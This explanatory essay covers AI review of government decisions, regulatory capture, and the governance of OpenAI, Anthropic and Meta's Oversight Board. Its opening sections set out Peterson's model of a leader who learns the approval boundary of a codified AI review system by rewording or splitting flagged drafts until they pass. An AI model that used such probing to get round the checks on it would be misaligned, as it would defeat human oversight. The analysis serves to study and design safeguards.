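Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* considers what happens when the government also uses AI to check whether decisions follow the rules. Its model sorts an executive's possible actions into clearly lawful, clearly unlawful and contested. For a tax office, auditing a company that filed false accounts is clearly lawful, and auditing a man because he donated to the opposition is clearly unlawful. Prioritizing audits of charities with "unusual campaigning expenses" is contested, because lawyers could argue for years about whether it is lawful.

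The review system must pass or flag every action, including contested ones. A pass only lets the agency go ahead, and a court may later disagree. The approval boundary is the line between the actions that pass and those that get flagged. Even if this line is exactly where honest overseers would want it, some contested actions that pass will still weaken a check on the government.

The system's designers decide on its scale, codification and safeguards. Scale is how much of the government's work goes through AI review. Codification is how standardised and repeatable the review is, so that the same case gets the same answer in every office. Safeguards include limits on how many drafts political leaders can submit, separation between the people who review a policy and those who carry it out, and courts or appeals bodies that can quickly reverse a bad decision.

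An institution that handles more cases has to rely more on codified rules because it has a limited number of human reviewers. Suppose an agency has enough people to examine 10,000 difficult cases a year. If it handles 50,000 cases, it can send one in five to a person. If it handles 500,000, it can send only one in fifty, so it needs firmer rules to settle the rest automatically.

Suppose a new leader inherits a codified AI review system and wants to escape the checks on his power. If he did something plainly illegal, the system's good records would probably get him caught. Instead, he could draft a contested policy, see that the system flags it, and rewrite the justification or split the policy in two until it passes. He could have tried this with human reviewers, but their answers would have been inconsistent, and each attempt would have told another person what he was planning. Because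 the system's answers are stable, he can reuse what he learns in other departments. Outside overseers usually can't test drafts of their own nearly as fast, so he learns what the system will pass long before they do.

Peterson's equations for this search combine into one formula for the leader's chance of at least one success:

*p* = 1 − (1 − ρψ)^(*MN*)

- ρ is the chance that a single attempt both passes review and could do serious damage to a check on power.
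- ψ is the chance that an action which passes stays in force long enough to do that damage.
- *M* is the number of attempts the leader can make at each decision point.
- *N* is the number of decision points that use the review system.

The paper doesn't put numbers on these, so the ones below are invented:

| Case | ρψ | *M* | *N* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small system | 0.01 | 2 | 5 | 10% |
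| Large system | 0.01 | 2 | 50 | 63% |
| Large system, with faster remedies that halve ψ | 0.005 | 2 | 50 | 39% |
| Large system, with more uniform criteria that double ρ | 0.02 | 2 | 50 | 87% |

The arithmetic is the same as for the tax office whose staff might leak, except that each extra attempt now helps the leader by raising the chance that at least one gets through. Halving the number of attempts he can make would lower that chance about as much as halving ψ.

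A leader may need more than one success, however. Orbán changed the courts, the electoral system and the prosecution service before his position was secure. Peterson's appendix allows for leaders who need several successes. If the leader in the large system needs three, his chance falls from 63% to 8%. More uniform criteria would then raise it to 32%, so uniformity matters more in this case, even though the overall danger is smaller.

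The formula also treats every attempt as independent and equally likely to work. A leader who learns from each rejection should do better on his tenth attempt than on his first, so the formula underestimates a patient leader's chance of eventually succeeding. If all the departments use the same software, an approach that fails in one will probably fail in the others, so a hundred attempts give him a lower chance of success than the formula predicts. But Peterson emphasises the danger that a trick which works in one department will work in many, which makes a weakness in shared software more damaging once someone finds it.

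### When more codification becomes harmful

Codification makes open abuse less likely to succeed, but it makes the approval boundary easier to learn. Peterson combines the two effects in a formula for the total chance that a leader of this kind escapes his checks:

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−μ)

*F*₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. μ measures how exposed the government is to abuse through contested actions, and e^(−μ) is the chance that no such abuse succeeds. In the simple version of the model, μ = μ₀ + η*xs*, where *x* is scale, *s* is codification (from 0 to 1), and η is larger when safeguards are weaker. μ₀ covers methods that need no AI review, such as most of what Orbán did.

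The first rules and records an agency introduces prevent a lot of open abuse, but later ones add less and less. The help that codification gives to an insider doesn't tail off in the same way. More codification becomes harmful once

(1 − *F*₀)η*x* > −d*F*₀/d*s*

The left side is the extra risk of abuse through contested actions, and the right side is the remaining benefit from deterring open abuse.

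The paper illustrates this with a case in which *F*₀ shrinks exponentially as codification rises. Suppose that open abuse has a 50% chance of success with no codification and about a 2.5% chance with full codification, and that μ₀ is zero. For a smaller system with η*x* = 0.3 and a larger one with η*x* = 1, the total risk is:

| Codification | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
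| 0.25 | 29% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 46% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 55% |
| 1 | 28% | 64% |

In the smaller system, codification helps until it reaches about 0.57, and even full codification is much safer than none. In the larger one, it starts to do harm at about 0.23, and full codification is worse than none. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about a government that standardises everything in a very large system while its safeguards stay the same, but no general reason to oppose written rules.

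Clearer rules might also leave less to argue about. If the tax office's rules said exactly which charities it could audit, a new leader would have fewer contested actions to try. Peterson accepts that the turning point could disappear if codification shrank the contested area quickly enough. He doubts that it would, because writing down criteria doesn't settle disagreements about values or about what a constitution means. How quickly codification shrinks the contested area is probably the most important uncertainty in the model, and nobody has measured it.

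Codification combines auditability, meaning records that let overseers see what happened and challenge it, with standardisation of what passes. An agency could separate the two. Peterson does so in an appendix and finds no turning point for either. More auditability lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged, while more standardisation raises it. An agency could therefore keep a full record of every draft, reason and reversal while sending difficult cases to people whose answers are harder to predict. This would be slower, and claimants with similar cases might get different results, which is a real drawback in a benefits office.

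The finding that auditability lowers risk depends partly on the model's assumption that records help overseers and not insiders. In practice, a searchable archive of past approvals would show a new minister's staff which arguments work, so it matters who can search it. Better records also reduce total risk by less when the contested route is more likely to succeed. If that route has a 63% chance of success, the reduction is only 37% as large as it would be if the route were closed.

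### Evidence that would test the model

Nobody has tested Peterson's model, and none of its quantities comes from data. A good test would compare agencies that rely on AI review to different degrees, before and after a change of government. Peterson predicts that after the change, contested actions will get through more often in agencies where AI review is widespread and uses stable, reusable criteria. The test should compare agencies under the same new government, because an ambitious government will take more contested actions everywhere.

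Peterson expects the effect to be strongest where political appointees can revise and resubmit drafts quickly and policies that pass take effect immediately, and weak where AI only gives advice. Peterson also expects that agencies which expand AI review during a crisis will later reverse only part of the expansion, because large systems are expensive to dismantle.

Drafts would provide the most direct evidence. Someone testing what the AI review allows would submit the same policy repeatedly with new justifications, or break it into pieces that each pass. Honest officials also rewrite rejected drafts, so investigators would have to check whether the final version fixed the problem or only described it differently. The theory would be seriously weakened if appointees' success rates did not improve with practice, or if contested actions got through just as often in comparable agencies without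 AI review.

This test requires agencies to keep their rejected drafts. Fifty-six federal agencies already report their uses of AI. If they start keeping those drafts before the next scheduled change of president, in January 2029, that change could provide a comparison.

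## How oversight bodies are captured

An archive of rejected drafts is a restraint only if an auditor is willing to open it and report what is there. Some of the people who pay for oversight would prefer an auditor who doesn't look closely. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to share the railways' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars have quoted this letter for decades as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but that it only records what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected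 to happen.

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A government can do things for firms that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. A few firms gain a lot from a rule like that, while millions of customers each lose a little, so the firms organise and the customers barely notice.

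Stigler's theory explains who wants to influence an overseer, but not why an overseer's silence is valuable. An inspector's silence, for example, is useful only if the inspector can see something that parliament can't.

### A model with three parties

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) bases its account of capture on information that only the overseer has. A principal, such as a parliament, wants to control an agent, such as a company or a ministry, but can't observe it directly, so it appoints a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of a problem. It can't forge proof but can hide it, and the principal can't tell whether a report of "nothing found" is honest. The agent may therefore offer the supervisor something for its silence. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied this reasoning to regulators in 1991.

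In a simplified form, a supervisor who cares only about money will report honestly if

*r* + *qF* ≥ *k*Δ

- *r* is the supervisor's reward for reporting.
- *F* is the penalty for hiding proof, and *q* is the chance of being caught, so *qF* is the expected penalty.
- Δ is what concealment is worth to the agent.
- *k* is the share of Δ that the agent can pass on to the supervisor. It is usually well below 1, because bribes are illegal and favours are clumsy.

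For example, an inspector finds that a water company has been cutting corners, and fixing the problem would cost the company $1 million. The company can pass on 20% of that to her by offering her a consultancy when she retires, so her silence is worth $200,000 to her. Reporting the problem would improve her chances of promotion, which she values at $10,000. If she hides it, there is a 10% chance that she is found out and loses a career worth $500,000, an expected loss of $50,000. Reporting is therefore worth $60,000 to her, less than the $200,000 she gets for silence, so she keeps quiet. She would report if the chance of discovery rose above 38%, or if the share the company can pass on fell below 6%.

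Most inspectors also want to do their job properly, and this motive belongs on the left side of the condition. It probably explains why many badly paid inspectors are honest. But Δ can keep growing while the value an inspector places on honesty and a career stays the same.

AI would probably give institutions more reason to suppress an auditor's findings. If one system decides half a million claims, a fault in it puts all those decisions in doubt, whereas a finding against one clerk affects only a few hundred. The Australian department behind Robodebt had a similar reason to keep a single tribunal ruling out of the news.

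AI could raise or lower *q*. Software can compare every inspector's reports with complaints, sensor readings and results from similar sites, which should expose more concealment, but it can also help a dishonest inspector write reports with none of the usual signs of fabrication. As for *k*, an agent would find it hard to bribe an AI reviewer, which has no use for a consultancy or a job after retirement. The people who choose the reviewer's supplier and set its thresholds could still be tempted by such offers, and the agent might need to win over only one of them.

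Drafting a formal finding can take weeks, so software that did the drafting would make reporting less of a burden for an inspector, which would raise *r*. *F* might fall, because an inspector who had hidden a problem could claim that the software cleared the site. Nobody has measured any of these effects, and their sum could be positive or negative.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on pay comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire certified auditors, who measure emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, though the other rules look strict. Auditors need recertification every two years, can't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence over a false report.

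*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them, and the industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audits scrapped, arguing that the regulator ignored them.

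Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues put a random half of the 473 factories that seemed to be subject to the audits in two regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

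The researchers also had engineers re-measure a sample of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit for airborne particles, and 73% as only just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

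The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is because factories slightly over the limit were unlikely to face severe penalties, even if auditors reported their pollution honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less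 than one and a half times the limit.

In the model's terms, random assignment lowered *k*, because a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The repeat measurements raised *q*, and the accuracy bonus raised *r*. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of these changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors if it had run longer. About three in ten factories filed no audit under either the old or the new rules.

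The auditors' fraud was visible in their reports because they invented so many readings just below the limit. Anyone with an AI model, or even a spreadsheet, could invent readings with a natural spread, and an analyst who saw only the reports would notice nothing odd. Repeating the measurements would still catch the fraud. Under New York City's law on hiring software, employers or their suppliers also choose and pay the auditor, and the law doesn't provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the audits.

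### Where overseers hope to work next

An overseer on a fixed salary may still be thinking about the next job. Many US patent examiners, who decide whether inventions deserve patents, leave after a few years to join the law firms whose applications they judged. Examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in private practice.

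Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The patent office sends each application to a specialist team and assigns it to an examiner there roughly at random, so examiners couldn't have produced this result by choosing easy cases from firms they favoured.

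Patent examiners were lenient towards their future employers and also towards other firms in the same postcode, where they might equally have found a job. This is hard to explain if they simply went to work for firms whose applications had impressed them. The leniency came to about 16 percentage points in years when private employers were hiring strongly and about 7 in weak years. Examiners who later left for private practice favoured firms near their old universities, where they tended to end up, while examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. The patents that examiners granted to their future employers also drew 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that weaker inventions were getting through.

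The prospect of a private job can also improve an overseer's work. Excluding patents that went to future or prospective employers, those granted by examiners who left for private firms received about 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann also cite research by deHaan and colleagues (2015) on the US financial regulator, which found that law firms defending companies against the regulator hired its harsher prosecutors. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* finds that companies appoint between 10% and 29% more former regulators after a substantial tightening of the rules those companies face, perhaps because they want people who understand the new rules. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't recommend banning such moves, partly because a ban could deter talented people from joining the patent office.

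Research on American banks shows that leniency can have causes unrelated to careers. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a fixed rotation of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who tended to raise it again afterwards. Banks appear to have tidied up their accounts in the six months before a federal visit. The leniency may have done harm, since banks failed more often in states whose examiners were most lenient relative to federal examiners.

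*Inconsistent Regulators* attributed part of this difference to capture in its 2012 version, but the 2013 version found no support for corruption as the cause, including regulators' hopes of a job in banking. State regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and they had less money and fewer skilled staff. An examiner who goes easy on a bank because its collapse would put people out of work is not acting for the bank's sake, even if the leniency is an expensive mistake.

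### What overseers can find out for themselves

Even overseers who expect no reward can fail if they know only what the overseen party tells them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough experts to certify new aircraft by itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that about 45 people at the FAA oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 who did this work.

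Boeing's 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down without pilot action. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. The panel found that Boeing had not explained the changes to the FAA clearly enough for the agency to assess them properly. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

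In 2020 the US House transport committee reported that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

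An overseer that believes a lie is not captured, because its judgement isn't biased towards anyone. Tirole's model doesn't cover this kind of deception, since it concerns whether a supervisor reports proof it has already found. For example, a bonus could not have led the FAA to report a test it didn't know about.

Other findings of the House committee look much more like capture. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The FAA's own engineers described cases in which they had the information they needed, but their managers overruled them on safety questions at Boeing's request.

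AI could reduce this kind of dependence. Forty-five people can't read everything that 1,500 people write, but AI could search all of it for changes like the one to MCAS if the overseer received the original engineering records. An overseer that received only a file prepared by the manufacturer's AI would be in the same position as the tribunal in the hypothetical benefits agency.

### Who can dismiss the overseer

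A leader who can dismiss overseers doesn't have to offer them anything to keep them quiet. If the water inspector worked for a minister who would be embarrassed by her finding, reporting it might carry a 30% chance of losing her $500,000 career. Her expected payoff from reporting would then fall from a $10,000 gain to a $140,000 loss. That is $90,000 worse than the $50,000 she expects to lose by hiding the problem, so she would keep quiet without a bribe.

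On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who audit and investigate federal departments from within. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and Trump gave neither. Eight of the inspectors sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, which is still in force, but she declined to reinstate the eight, partly because the president could send the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

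In late January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews the government's counter-terrorism surveillance. That left the board with one member, too few to issue official reports or open new investigations. In May 2025 a judge ruled that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed dozens of members of independent commissions whose statutes require a good reason for removal. One was Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. According to the ABA Journal, Trump gave no cause when he dismissed her and the commission's other Democrat in March 2025, although the law allowed removal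 only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, overruling a precedent from 1935. The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove at will any commissioner who exercises some of it. In a separate case that day, *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld the protection from removal at will for governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

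The *Slaughter* ruling covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Texas Standard lists the Merit Systems Protection Board among those in doubt. The board hears appeals from federal employees who have lost their jobs, so its independence also matters to officials who might refuse an order. The court didn't decide whether the president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may also affect the job protections of ordinary civil servants.

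A good democratic argument for the ruling is that voters can replace a president but not a commissioner, and overseers whom nobody can remove may become entrenched themselves. Orbán's appointees were still in office after Hungarians voted his party out. The argument is weakest for bodies that investigate the president's administration, because voters depend on them to find out what the administration has done.

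### What counts as proof of capture

Many claims of capture rest on little more than a suspicious story. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, calls the idea "much-abused" and asks for more rigour. Carpenter and Moss have the same complaint, and propose that anyone who alleges capture should do all of the following:

- State what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that evidence could show the statement to be mistaken.
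- Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Stigler's own method would fail this test because it deduces a regulation's purpose from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that this is flawed because every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is practically certain to find some. Carpenter and Moss also object that people who diagnose capture often go straight on to recommend abolishing the regulator.

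Their standard is very hard to meet. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves admit there is probably no case that satisfies it without controversy. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which American airlines could fly which routes, to be the closest. The cases above fall short in different places:

| Case | Did oversight move towards the overseen party? | Did the overseen party bring this about? |
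|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Yes, as the repeat measurements show | Probably, since factories could shop for lenient auditors, but nobody recorded the deals |
| US patent examiners | Yes, for future and likely employers | Not shown, since examiners may have courted the firms unprompted |
| State bank examiners | They were lenient, but how strict they should have been is debatable | No evidence that it did |
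| The FAA and Boeing | Yes, where managers overruled their engineers | Yes, according to the House committee |
| US inspectors general and the privacy board | Not yet shown | The president removed them deliberately |

The dismissals in the last row are the most open attempt to control an overseer, but they don't show that the offices are now lenient toward the administration. Proving that would require comparing their investigations before and after January 2025. The privacy board's case is a little different, because a board that can't act has stopped overseeing anyone, whatever its remaining member's views.

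Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it leaves out overseers who gradually come to favour the people they oversee without anyone influencing them to. This is still capture in the looser sense of a consistent bias, and a claimant who loses an appeal because of it is harmed as much as if someone had planned it. But the remedy depends on the cause. Barring state bank examiners from taking jobs in banking, for instance, would do nothing about their shortage of staff.

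Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regulator, and weak when the overseer still does more good than harm. In the book's conclusion, they write that most regulation, perhaps all, is weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common. The examples here mostly support them. Few people would rather fly in uncertified aircraft, and the patent examiners who favoured future employers otherwise seem to have done good work. Gujarat's old audits came closest to strong capture, because factories were paying for reports that gave the regulator almost no useful information, but new rules on how auditors were chosen, paid and checked fixed much of the problem.

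Because this distinction depends on an overseer's whole record, it can hide the failure that matters most for entrenchment. An audit office might carry out thousands of routine checks honestly and stay silent only once, when its finding would have brought down the government. By Carpenter and Moss's measure, it could still count as only weakly captured, since it would be doing more good than harm. Tirole's condition suggests that an overseer is most likely to stay silent in such a case, because Δ is largest when the people in charge stand to lose their hold on the institution.

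## Who oversees the AI companies

By Tirole's reasoning, the people who oversee the leading AI companies should be among the most tempted to stay quiet, because a finding that delays one model could cost its maker billions of dollars. Some of these overseers are public regulators, and others sit on boards and trusts that the companies designed.

### Influence on regulators

Researchers have documented a lot of industry influence over AI policy, but they have not yet shown that AI companies have captured a regulator. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, drawn from news stories that seven experts discussed weekly for about ten months. The list includes lobbying, bribery and hiring former officials, but also hyping a product, disregarding existing laws and complaining in public about unfair rules.

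The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The team filtered and sampled these from more than 24,000 search results. They counted 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common kind, followed by breaking laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreting them in contentious ways.

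The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Ten of the 25 forum articles mention lobbying, compared with two of the 75 from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 articles their labels had no mechanism in common. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. This is a standard way to code texts, but a different pair might have reached different totals.

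Birhane and colleagues did not try to establish whether any of this changed what regulators did, so their count can't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* includes a similar caution about cause and effect. Some of the mechanisms would not prove capture however many cases were found. For example, a company that trains its model on pirated books may have broken copyright law, but it has not captured a regulator, and a court may still rule against it.

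Companies helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say the drafters weakened the code at each stage until its human rights protections became optional.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, used a stricter definition of capture, adapted partly from Carpenter's work. In early 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts, none of whom worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most did not think the companies had captured US policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies warn that regulation would let China win. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because officials can't match their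 knowledge.

Stigler expected firms to seek rules that keep competitors out, but most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. This kind of capture is especially hard to prove because it requires showing what Congress would have done without the lobbying and that the public would have been better off. The interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so even with perfect evidence of what Congress would have done, they might not have agreed on whether the public would have been better off.

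Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains that member states and the European Commission share enforcement of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the voluntary code can use it to show compliance with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the wording of the Act, the code and earlier ethics guidelines. They argue that large technology companies have become "co-stewards" of their own regulation because they help implement it and supply much of the expertise and computing infrastructure that public authorities rely on.

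CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* points out that this is an interpretation. Independent experts wrote the code after hearing from nearly 1,000 stakeholders, companies can comply with the law without signing the code, and the Commission's AI Office still enforces the law. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 19 days before the study appeared, so nobody could have seen by then whether the Commission is lenient with companies that sign. How often the AI Office rejects signatories' own risk assessments will be much better evidence of leniency than the wording of the code.

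### OpenAI's board and its Foundation

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its board kept control when OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the directors had no duty to increase profits. Four of the six voted to remove Altman and said that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

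Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of them held valuable equity in OpenAI. Altman returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*. Only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board. A law firm that reviewed the affair found a breakdown in trust. It concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

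OpenAI's directors lost because they could not run the company without its staff, not because anyone overruled them. A dictator can be stopped by the same dependence. The staff revolt could be seen as a healthy check on a board that had barely explained itself. But the staff had a lot of money at stake, and OpenAI had set up its board so that money would not decide such questions.

A walkout would do less harm to a company that uses AI for most of its research, so a future board might find it easier to dismiss a chief executive. The chief executive would also find it easier to ignore employees who object to something the board hasn't noticed.

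OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. The Foundation elects the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The Foundation's safety and security committee can stop the company from releasing a model.

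The main weakness is that the two boards consist largely of the same people. When the new structure took effect, every Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who were not on the company's board. Even then, most of the people with the power to remove the company's directors would be company directors themselves.

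The attorneys general are more independent. Voters elect them, and they can hold OpenAI to the agreement. But they could also agree to relax it. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to because its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

All seven of Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, according to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic.

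Earlier that year the company had created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust was to elect one of the five directors at first, and eventually three. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

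loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, sets out how this worked in early October, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. Holders of ordinary shares had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president. Other investors had elected one director. But one of the trust's seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. Until someone filled that seat, the trust's majority existed only on paper.

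The trust has kept its right to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors since the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Shareholders elect the rest, but a company owned by the founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use this share. Four founders can therefore win any general shareholder vote, even if every other investor opposes them. If the trustees also decide by majority, three trustees and four founders could choose the whole board. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own.

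The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and has to work through the directors it elects, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. This is slower than what OpenAI's board did in 2023, but it may be sturdier, because the trustees could replace directors who gave in to staff or investors.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The prospectus also warns investors that the company may make decisions that hurt its share price. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate the case for protecting such decisions. Musk offered so much more than the company was worth that refusing would have breached the directors'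 duty to shareholders, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse.

The same protection also works against critics with better motives than a hostile buyer's. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes a side effect. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that an independent committee must nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, which gives an executive a say in who joins a board that the trust exists to keep independent.

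Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year. Shareholders who wanted a different board would then need at least two elections to replace most of the directors, and they still could not replace the ones the trust had elected.

The trustees themselves face few checks. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal article, calls the trust opaque, and loops noted in October that the agreement governing it was not public. Fortune reports that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust. Investors could use this "kill switch" if the trustees neglected or abused their job, but the trustees are there to resist pressure from those same investors.

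Members of the public can't sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, because Delaware law allows only shareholders to do so. The stock market listing made it easier for shareholders to sue, since they now need only $2 million worth of shares rather than 2% of the company. They would still struggle to win, because Anthropic has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit to humanity and how to measure it.

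### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board that Meta set up in 2020 often overrules the company, but on much smaller questions. Meta has to carry out its rulings on individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In 2023 the board issued more than 50 decisions and overturned Meta's original decision in about 90% of them. The board picks a few dozen cases from hundreds of thousands of appeals, and in many of them Meta had already admitted its mistake before the board ruled, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often Meta is wrong across all posts.

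Meta's Oversight Board can only make recommendations on anything wider than a single post. In 2023 it ruled that Meta should have removed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and it called for a six-month suspension of his accounts. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend him. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had made the changes hastily, but it had no power to reverse them.

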